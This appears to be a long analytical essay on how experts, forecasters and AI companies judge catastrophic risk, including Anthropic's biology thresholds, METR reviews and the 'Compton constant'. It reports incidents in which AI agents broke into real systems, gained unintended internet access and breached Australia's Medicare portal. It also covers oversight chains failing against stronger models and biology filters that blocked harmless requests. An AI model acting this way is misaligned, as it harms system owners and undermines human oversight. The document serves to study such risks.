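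Experts sometimes worry more about a risk than the public does. Ann Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a 1987 study in which experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, near the top of a list of 31 environmental problems. In opinion polls from about the same time, the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower and worried most about chemical waste and water pollution. The agency's experts knew a great deal about radon and had no product to defend.

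### Overconfidence without a motive

Scientists can also be overconfident when they have nothing to gain from a particular answer. A physicist who measures a particle's mass usually doesn't mind whether it turns out slightly heavier or lighter, but must state how large the error might be. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff checked how accurate such error estimates were. For 306 estimates of particle properties, the true value fell outside the physicists' 98% ranges 7% of the time, when it should have done so about 2% of the time. In seven smaller sets of measurements, the rate ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

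If errors follow the usual bell curve, a 98% range that fails 14% of the time is only about 1.6 times too narrow, but this has a much larger effect on the estimated probability of rare events. Suppose a physicist whose error margins are too narrow by this factor concludes that some outcome is five standard deviations away, and so has a probability of about one in 1.7 million. With the margins corrected, the probability is about one in 660. Overconfidence that hardly matters when measuring a particle can therefore make a catastrophe seem far less likely than it is, and replacing the insider with an outsider who has no stake will not correct it.

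### Managers and engineers at NASA

NASA insiders disagreed about the risk of losing a shuttle. Engineers put it at one in 100 per launch, and managers at one in 100,000. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the *Challenger* disaster, Richard Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

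Of almost 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed. NASA managers discounted this record because those rockets carried no people, whereas the shuttle did. They argued that the shuttle's probability of success was therefore "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

He found a similar spread of opinion about the shuttle's three main engines alone.

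| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

People further removed from those responsible for the product gave higher estimates, even among engineers who understood it. Four estimates are too few to establish a pattern, but the differences resemble the split among the toxicologists.

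Feynman, a theoretical physicist and so an adjacent expert, made a rough estimate. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Engineers had apparently fixed many of the faults, but Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the chance of a new surprise at one in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known faults that remained unfixed.

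The shuttle's later record supported the engineers' view of the overall risk, but it is much weaker evidence about the engines, because main engine failure caused neither of the two shuttle losses. Even if the engines had carried a one in 100 risk of destroying the shuttle on each mission, there would have been a 26% chance of flying all 135 missions without such a loss.

Officials elsewhere have made the same sort of mistake. Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* quotes a Ukrainian power minister who, two months before the Chernobyl accident, put the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years. People remember the remark because of the accident, so it is little more than an illustration.

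Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, use the *Challenger* disaster to argue that institutions should listen when their experts warn of catastrophe. They admit that the experts were unusually easy to identify in that case, because the engineers who gave the warning had designed the part they predicted would fail. Nobody has designed the future AI systems that some researchers fear, so it is less obvious whose estimate of that danger deserves the most weight.

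### A tournament on human extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and skilled generalists argued with each other. The specialists were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or extinction risk in general. The generalists were superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions that were settled within two years.

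Participants forecast alone at first, then worked in teams, where they read one another's reasons and could revise their numbers. Because forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to reward accuracy, the organisers rewarded people on the long-run questions for predicting what other participants would forecast, and gave prizes for persuasive explanations. This encouraged people to take the other side's opinions seriously, but it also rewarded them for correctly predicting forecasts that might be wrong.

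Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall medians. For AI, the expert figure comes from the AI specialists only.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

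The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. The experts were the more worried group, the reverse of what critics of the colliders would have expected. But many of the experts studied these dangers for a living, and most were not insiders like the physicists at Brookhaven, who were judging a machine they wanted to use. The tournament also compared two communities as well as two kinds of skill. About 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that gives high priority to preventing extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

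People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Knowledge of neural networks can't explain why someone is more worried about nuclear war, so a general sense of how fragile the world is probably accounts for part of the disagreement.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite months of discussion and the prizes. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for their existing beliefs on questions that could not prove them embarrassingly wrong for decades. As evidence for the second explanation, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.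 These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

There were also practical reasons. Some participants later complained that written comments were a poor way to settle such complicated arguments, and that replies took too long. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller follow-up with 22 people and a narrower question. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two sides also looked for events before 2030 that would most change their minds.

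### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The figures below are the probabilities each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
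| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the real figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also stayed more expensive than either group had predicted, and the experts were further off. They seem to have expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

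The two groups were almost equally accurate across all the questions. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual did not beat simple rules that assumed nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason for anyone relying on a panel to collect independent estimates before its members start to agree with each other.

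The institute had hoped to use participants' short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run fears to trust, but it found no significant correlation between accuracy and fear. The most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

Waiting longer will do little to show which group is right if the only evidence is whether the catastrophe has happened. If the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are each spread evenly over the years to 2100, the chance of getting safely to 2030 is 99.7% on the first forecast and 99.96% on the second, so a safe 2030 would barely favor the superforecasters. Even a safe 2100 would shift the odds between the two forecasts by less than 3%, and if extinction did happen, nobody would be left to compare them.

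Short-run results are more useful for testing the reasons behind a forecast. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI when the organisers asked them to assume that AI would match or transform human work by 2070. A person whose low estimate depended on slow progress should therefore have raised it after the olympiad result, but someone who expected rapid progress and doubted that even very capable AI could kill everybody had much less reason to do so.

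One of the gaps left by that debate has since narrowed. The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a regular survey of AI specialists, superforecasters and the public, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the superforecasters gave a median date of 2047 for AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work, while the experts gave 2050. Since the previous summer, the superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's importance about twice as much as the experts had.

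Both groups may still be underestimating how fast AI is improving. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

### What AI researchers say about extreme risk

The researchers who build AI are closer to being insiders than most of the tournament's experts were. In the largest survey of them, conducted in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats the survey's best-known result. The 1,321 researchers who were asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median of 5% and a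 mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

Only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted took part. If half of those who answered put the risk at 5% or more, and everyone who didn't take part thought it was zero, then only about one in 13 of those contacted would put it at 5% or more. That assumption is far too pessimistic about the survey, but nobody has measured how far it is from the truth. The organisers paid people to take part, which should have attracted some without strong feelings about the subject.

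Small differences in wording also changed the answers. Other respondents in 2023 were asked a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment because humans cannot control AI. Their median answer was 10%, even though a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than a disaster with any cause. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that it asks about several topics in more than one way because earlier answers had varied with how questions were asked.

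The most extreme example comes from the public. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) notes that people who gave the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. People who answered in the form "one in so many", after seeing examples of rare events, had a median answer of one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The examples may have had as much effect as the format. Experts who had already thought about the number would probably change their answers less, but the institute had not tested this when it published the result.

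Surveys also define "catastrophe" very differently, so accurate news reports of two surveys can leave readers with opposite impressions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing much changed. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, or some 800 million people, within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progressed slowly and 1% if it progressed rapidly. By 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%.

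Members of the public on the 2026 panel thought a major AI accident less likely than the experts and superforecasters did. They gave a 35% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, while the experts gave 62% and the superforecasters 70%. Yet in the spring survey the public had been less likely than either group to expect AI's overall effect on the United States to be good. The specialists apparently expected both larger benefits and more accidents.

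How researchers report the answers matters too. The panel's organisers asked what share of the panellists would say in 2030 that AI had advanced rapidly. The average answer was 23%, which the organisers first presented as the probability of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that they corrected the wording after critics pointed out the difference.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers still seems to be the standard comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 AI models the same question and compared their answers with the researchers'. The models' typical answer was twice the researchers' median. The models learned from what people have written, so their answers reflect the human debate more than they provide an independent opinion.

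### Who enters a field, and who answers

A person who thinks particle colliders might destroy the Earth is unlikely to become a particle physicist. This selection makes a field look less worried than an equally well-informed group of outsiders would be, even if nobody adjusts their judgment to suit an employer. In AI, selection has worked in both directions. Many researchers joined because they found the work exciting or useful, while others came to study its dangers because they already feared them. Some worried people also work at AI companies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

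*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The arguments for concern may persuade the experts who read them, but it is equally possible that only experts who are already concerned read them. To find out which is true, someone would have to give the arguments to randomly chosen researchers and measure their opinions before and after.

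Self-selection can greatly skew a survey's results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a version of the 2023 question. The average answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. The wording was slightly different and AI had advanced since 2023, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared AI company employees' forecasts of growth and jobs with those of economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The employees had a clear financial interest in the technology, but their median forecast for American economic growth was 2.5% a year, the same as every other group's. Forecasts varied much more within groups than between them. It is unknown whether this holds for forecasts of catastrophe, because employees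 may find it easier to be frank about growth than about whether their own product could kill people.

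## How AI companies and outside reviewers assess the risks of frontier models

AI companies decide whether to release a model mostly by assessing what it can do and whether their safeguards would prevent its worst uses. They do not usually base the decision on how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, because estimates of that probability differ too much, even among experts.

### From tests to a release decision

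A frontier model is at least as capable as the most advanced existing models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares several ways of setting limits on such models. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, such as the 10<sup>25</sup> operations above which the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. It is easy to check but only loosely related to danger. A capability threshold is an ability that calls for extra safeguards, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a disaster of a given size.

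Older industries use risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, failures that prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear regulator calls a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and her co-authors want AI companies to adopt such limits, but they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for companies to base release decisions directly on them. They suggest using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds.

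At a 2024 summit in South Korea, 16 companies promised to define which risks they would consider intolerable. They were allowed to define them by capabilities alone, and Koessler and colleagues found it unclear whether the resulting limits kept the risk acceptable. A laboratory can therefore use capability thresholds, like the four risk levels of Asilomar, to decide when to add precautions, but not to judge whether those precautions are enough.

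Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it tests several versions of a model during training, including one without the usual safety training, so that refusals don't hide what the model could do. It combines automated tests with attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. It publishes the results in a system card with each release, and regularly assesses all its models together in a risk report.

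A company can decide to release a model with different safeguards for different users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser ones, and organisations must apply to use it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case. In one part, Anthropic uses eight numbered claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The first claim is that the models are probably not very good at hiding what they do. Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent writer who reviews these documents, notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. Littlewood and Wright studied the same kind of shared weakness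 in engineering.

Mowshowitz also rejects the seventh claim, that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. Anthropic lists eight routes to disaster and argues that each is closed. He objects that readers learn little from this about a route that nobody listed. Bridgman wrote much the same to Bethe in 1946.

Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February and "low" in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but had become less certain after a series of incidents. Anthropic thus made the correction for argument error that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recommended, but without numbers. Outsiders can't tell whether "low" means one in 100 or one in a million. For a disaster that killed everyone, those odds would mean 80 million or 8,000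 expected deaths.

### A judgment about biological weapons

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

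The evidence on the first threshold came largely from automated tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On questions about virology images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic plans to retire another test because it doubts that designs that score well would work in a laboratory. It admits that nobody can be fully confident whether a model crosses CB-1, and it assumes that the model does.

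For the second threshold, Anthropic relied heavily on people's opinions. Experts in biology and chemistry tried to plan an attack with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4.

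In another, less reassuring exercise, five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included plant disease experts. The graders could not reliably tell those teams' plans from the others, and the best team without such an expert beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

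The defensive task was a sensible choice because, like the NIH's mouse virus, it let researchers study the hazard without creating it. The result suggests that the model can largely make up for missing specialist knowledge, at least on paper. Anthropic agrees, but judged that the model could not replace one of the world's few leading experts, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, overconfidence, and mistakes that take expertise to catch. These are real limitations, but the company had not said beforehand how much each would have to improve for the model to cross the threshold. It holds the judgment "with some uncertainty" and applied extra biology safeguards anyway.

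Mythos 5.2, released ten weeks later, received the same verdict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from two new exercises. In 27 of 32 responses, the task was judged impossible to complete in 16 hours without the model. Graders of one exercise estimated that reproducing the work without AI would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had probably not crossed CB-2, but complains that such verdicts are ultimately "a function of vibes" and asks what score would have produced a different one. He also doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

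His question matters more than his agreement because, unless a failing result is fixed in advance, a company can find a reason why almost any score doesn't count as one. Kent wanted physicists to agree on their limits before they had a machine to defend, and the same remedy would work for AI companies.

### A threshold that moved

Anthropic changed its written definition of CB-2 in 2026. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover a model that could "significantly help" people develop new weapons, and now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In the Mythos 5 system card in June, Anthropic had called its verdict "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the old wording.

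The new definition is more precise, and Mowshowitz considers it a reasonable main scenario, but he worries about considering only that one. He is more troubled by companies' habit of changing the rules when a model comes close to breaking them. Thresholds began as promises to take certain precautions if a model could do a certain thing. He now expects companies to revise a threshold if a model crosses it in some harmless way, and to take extra care if a model looks dangerous without crossing it. He thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have mostly made good release decisions this way. But outsiders then have to trust the company's judgment, which the thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary.

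Precautions can also obstruct harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because too many of them were harmless. It continued to block work that could be used for good or harm in fields such as virology and toxicology. Relaxing rules that restrict the wrong people is reasonable, as it was for the NIH in 1978, but the NIH invited public comment first.

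### Novices in a real laboratory

A model that answers questions about viruses better than experts do might still be little help to someone with no laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet while doing laboratory tasks like those involved in making a virus.

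About 5% of the AI group (roughly four people) completed the core set of tasks, against about 7% of the internet group (roughly five people). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

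The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It cannot rule out a smaller effect that would still matter, because so few people finished that even a true doubling of the completion rate would probably have gone undetected. The volunteers also used models more than a year older than Mythos 5.1. Such experiments take months, and companies have released newer models by the time the results are published.

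Scientists often argue that making a weapon requires tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily write down. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn that safety assessments that rely on this barrier may be falsely reassuring. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the difficult chemistry needed to make an explosive. But a single success is little evidence of how many people tried and failed, and success with explosives may not carry over to viruses. Hong's trial gives a better idea of the barrier's strength. The barrier stopped more than nine in ten novices, but a few got past it without any AI.

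Companies also have records of what people try to do with their models. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers misuse, including biological misuse, that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reports that some of the people involved had attempted research that could have led to biological weapons. But Anthropic (2026) describes the cases in the report as its most notable, not a complete count, so they cannot show how common such misuse is. Almost none involved its most powerful class of models, so they are also little evidence of how much those models would add to the risk.

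### Eleven months without a filter

The August risk report disclosed a failure that no test of a model's abilities could have found. Anthropic uses automatic filters to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, those filters did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged some 133 million messages and replies with the models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the records that would have revealed the problem.

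Anthropic used one of its own models to search the old conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's staff. All but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people were supposed to ask for dangerous things. Employees read those 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clear misuse. No person read the conversations the model didn't flag, so the search could have missed misuse that the model failed to recognize.

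In February, while the filters were still off, Anthropic had rated the risk of its models contributing to such weapons as very low. It later admitted that it had not considered the contractor platforms, and it corrected the rating to low. Its theory may have been sound, but its assessment left out part of its own operations, much as Castle Bravo's designers failed to account for lithium-7.

Anthropic handled the near-miss better than Dillon and Tinsley would have predicted. It concluded that it probably had other gaps of the same kind, and it had already found one. It did not treat the lack of harm as proof that its system worked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests because somebody had set up the test environment wrongly. Mowshowitz points out that the models had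 unintended internet access 141,006 times in those tests, and that the company noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

### What outside reviewers have found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of these assessments with access to non-public material. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The concern is that AI able to do the work of whole research teams might speed up the development of weapons, or of AI itself, so much that governments could not respond in time.

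The evidence included a survey of Anthropic employees who used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the answer choices too coarse and the framing poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also found that the reasoning overlooked that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it automated the whole process. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the original evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests.

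Kent had reached a similar position on RHIC. He thought the danger was probably nonexistent but the published argument was inadequate. METR could go further than Kent because it had better access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions earlier access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version after the review. But METR published its findings in May, about three months after the report it had reviewed, and people had been using the model throughout that time.

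In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

Outside measurements can also cast doubt on a company's judgment that a model is below a threshold. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress for a sustained period. Shortly before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that the new model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz strongly disagreed. If METR and Anthropic are measuring the same thing, the best estimate is just below the threshold, but much of the range is above it. A cautious company would want the whole range to be below it.

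Outside review of the biology verdict has been more limited. Other organisations built several of the tests for Mythos 5.1, and outside experts took part in the exercises, but Anthropic's system card includes no independent verdict on CB-2. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission, can request an external review of any risk report but did not do so in August.

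Anthropic asked Claude to review part of that report, with access to the company's internal messages and code. The review took 24 minutes. Claude first acknowledged its conflict of interest, then criticised one section as more reassuring than the evidence justified and objected to the removal of an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not fix the section first. Claude's access helped it find things that an outsider could not have known to look for. But if the models share a flaw that makes them untrustworthy, a review by one of them is the kind least likely to reveal it.

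### Stopping work, and telling people

Companies sometimes give up money or time for safety. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. During that pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards. A successor came out in November.

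Anthropic had earlier kept its first Mythos model from the public. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that if it had been released, anyone with a credit card could have used it to find unknown flaws in every major operating system. Like Berg's decision to stop his own experiment, these choices are more convincing than a reassuring statement because those who made them gave something up. OpenAI's eleven-day pause was a much smaller sacrifice than the seven months that biologists waited before Asilomar, although no agreement obliged OpenAI's rivals to wait too. Companies may also gain from restraint, since withholding a model as too dangerous to sell advertises how capable it is.

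Stopping work does not protect people who need to know what has already happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For three months, the people responsible for the portal could not check for damage or warn anyone. Late notice, whatever the reason for it, takes away people's choice as completely as Compton did when he withheld a danger from the president of his university because he expected the wrong answer.

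### How far the earlier cases apply

Scholars often compare AI with nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, belongs largely to private companies and is developing quickly and unpredictably. Hatz answers that such differences can make the comparison useful, for example by showing which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

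The most important difference for judging risk is that AI has no settled theory. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could show that a bomb supplied far too little energy to ignite the air, and their conclusion hardly depended on the details. Nobody can use similar equations to work out what a trained model will be able to do or will tend to do. Companies have to test the model, and it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one.

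Physicists could examine billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions, but there is no older population of AI models to study. The nearest natural equivalent is human experts, and Anthropic compares its models with them when it asks whether a model could replace an expert. The world has so far survived having such experts, but they are few and most would refuse to help someone cause harm. A model whose safeguards failed could help thousands of people at once.

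Unlike Trinity's physicists, AI companies release their systems repeatedly and can learn from small failures, as laboratories can from needle pricks. They learned a good deal from the incidents of 2026. They can infer much less from the absence of a catastrophe. Thirty releases without one would give an upper bound of about 10% on the risk per release, and even that assumes the next model is like the last, although companies build each one to be more capable.

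The rivalry in AI has a precedent in the Manhattan Project, which began as a race against Germany, but biologists and collider physicists faced nothing so intense. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that competition between the United States and China could lead both countries to neglect safety, although they see little sign that China is yet racing towards superintelligence. Some studies that Hatz reviews are pessimistic about using a lead to gain time for safety work. One notes that Soviet spies kept their country close behind Los Alamos, so a leading AI company might have little time before others caught up. In another study's mathematical model, investing in safety can even increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

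Rivalry also gives companies an excuse for the risks they add. Anthropic's August report considers both the total risk from its models and the extra risk they add given that other companies' models exist. That extra risk is relevant to whether one company should stop. But if every company reasons that its rivals would do the same harm anyway, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk keeps growing.

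Brookhaven's physicists defended their machine, but the head of Anthropic and many AI researchers have estimated a substantial chance of catastrophe from AI. In September 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, one of its researchers resigned over what he saw as irresponsible development by the company and its competitors. Giving up a job is strong evidence that a warning is sincere, but warnings from a company that keeps building AI are harder to interpret. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of existential risk and an arms race has helped AI companies take over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to the public. Some insiders may be sincere even if their employers benefit from the warnings, so listeners can't correct for insiders' stake in AI simply by assuming that the true risk is higher than they say.

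### The "Compton constant"

Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the risks of their systems, as physicists did before the first nuclear test in 1945. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he urged them to work out the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. His own calculation put the probability at 90%.

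This is based on *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper he wrote with three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It examines a popular plan for controlling very capable AI, in which people use a weaker model they trust to supervise a stronger one. Once they trust the stronger model, they can use it to supervise the next.

The four researchers treated supervision as a game between the two models and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. A player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of 11. The researchers had language models play four games: a debate, a deduction game called Mafia, a search for malicious computer code, and a contest called Wargames. They then calculated how well the best chain of supervisors would do against a model 400 points stronger than the first supervisor.

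| Game | Supervision succeeds | Supervision fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Malicious code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% |

The results are useful evidence that nobody should rely on this plan alone, though they fall far short of showing a 90% chance of losing control of AI. Two of the games give a failure rate of about 90%, but debate gives 48%, and nobody knows which game most resembles the real problem. The ratings also come from current models playing artificial games, and are extrapolated well beyond the range anyone could check.

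Even if the failure rate were exactly 90%, it would be only one part of the calculation:

*P*(loss of control) = *P*(AI tries to escape) × *P*(supervision fails) × *P*(nothing else stops it)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If the first were 20% and the last 50%, the answer would be 9%. Those two figures are invented, but so is the assumption that both are 100%, which is what turns a 90% failure rate into a 90% chance of catastrophe. A superintelligence far more than 400 points ahead would push the middle figure up. It would not settle the other two.

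At Los Alamos, even pessimistic inputs left a huge margin of safety. With AI, pessimistic inputs make disaster almost certain and optimistic ones make the risk very small, so the result depends on which inputs are chosen. Tegmark's comparison with Compton fits more closely than he intended, because Compton's number was also open to doubt, and Bethe thought Compton had invented it.

Tegmark hopes that a figure calculated by several companies would create the political will for international safety rules. Asking for the calculation would help because a company would have to write down its assumptions, which others could then challenge. But Koessler and her colleagues warn that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Fouchier's estimate of once in 33 billion years shows how easily a few round numbers can produce a low one. Agreement among the companies would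 add little evidence if they all used the same tests and had the same reason to want a low estimate.

### Who should decide

The best argument for self-assessment is that nobody else can act as fast or knows as much. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic learned that some contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use, including an early Mythos. It cut them off within 90 minutes, which a government inspector could not have done. But the contractors had been able to reach that model for about two weeks without the company noticing. A company that assesses its own models also writes the thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them and can change the wording afterwards.

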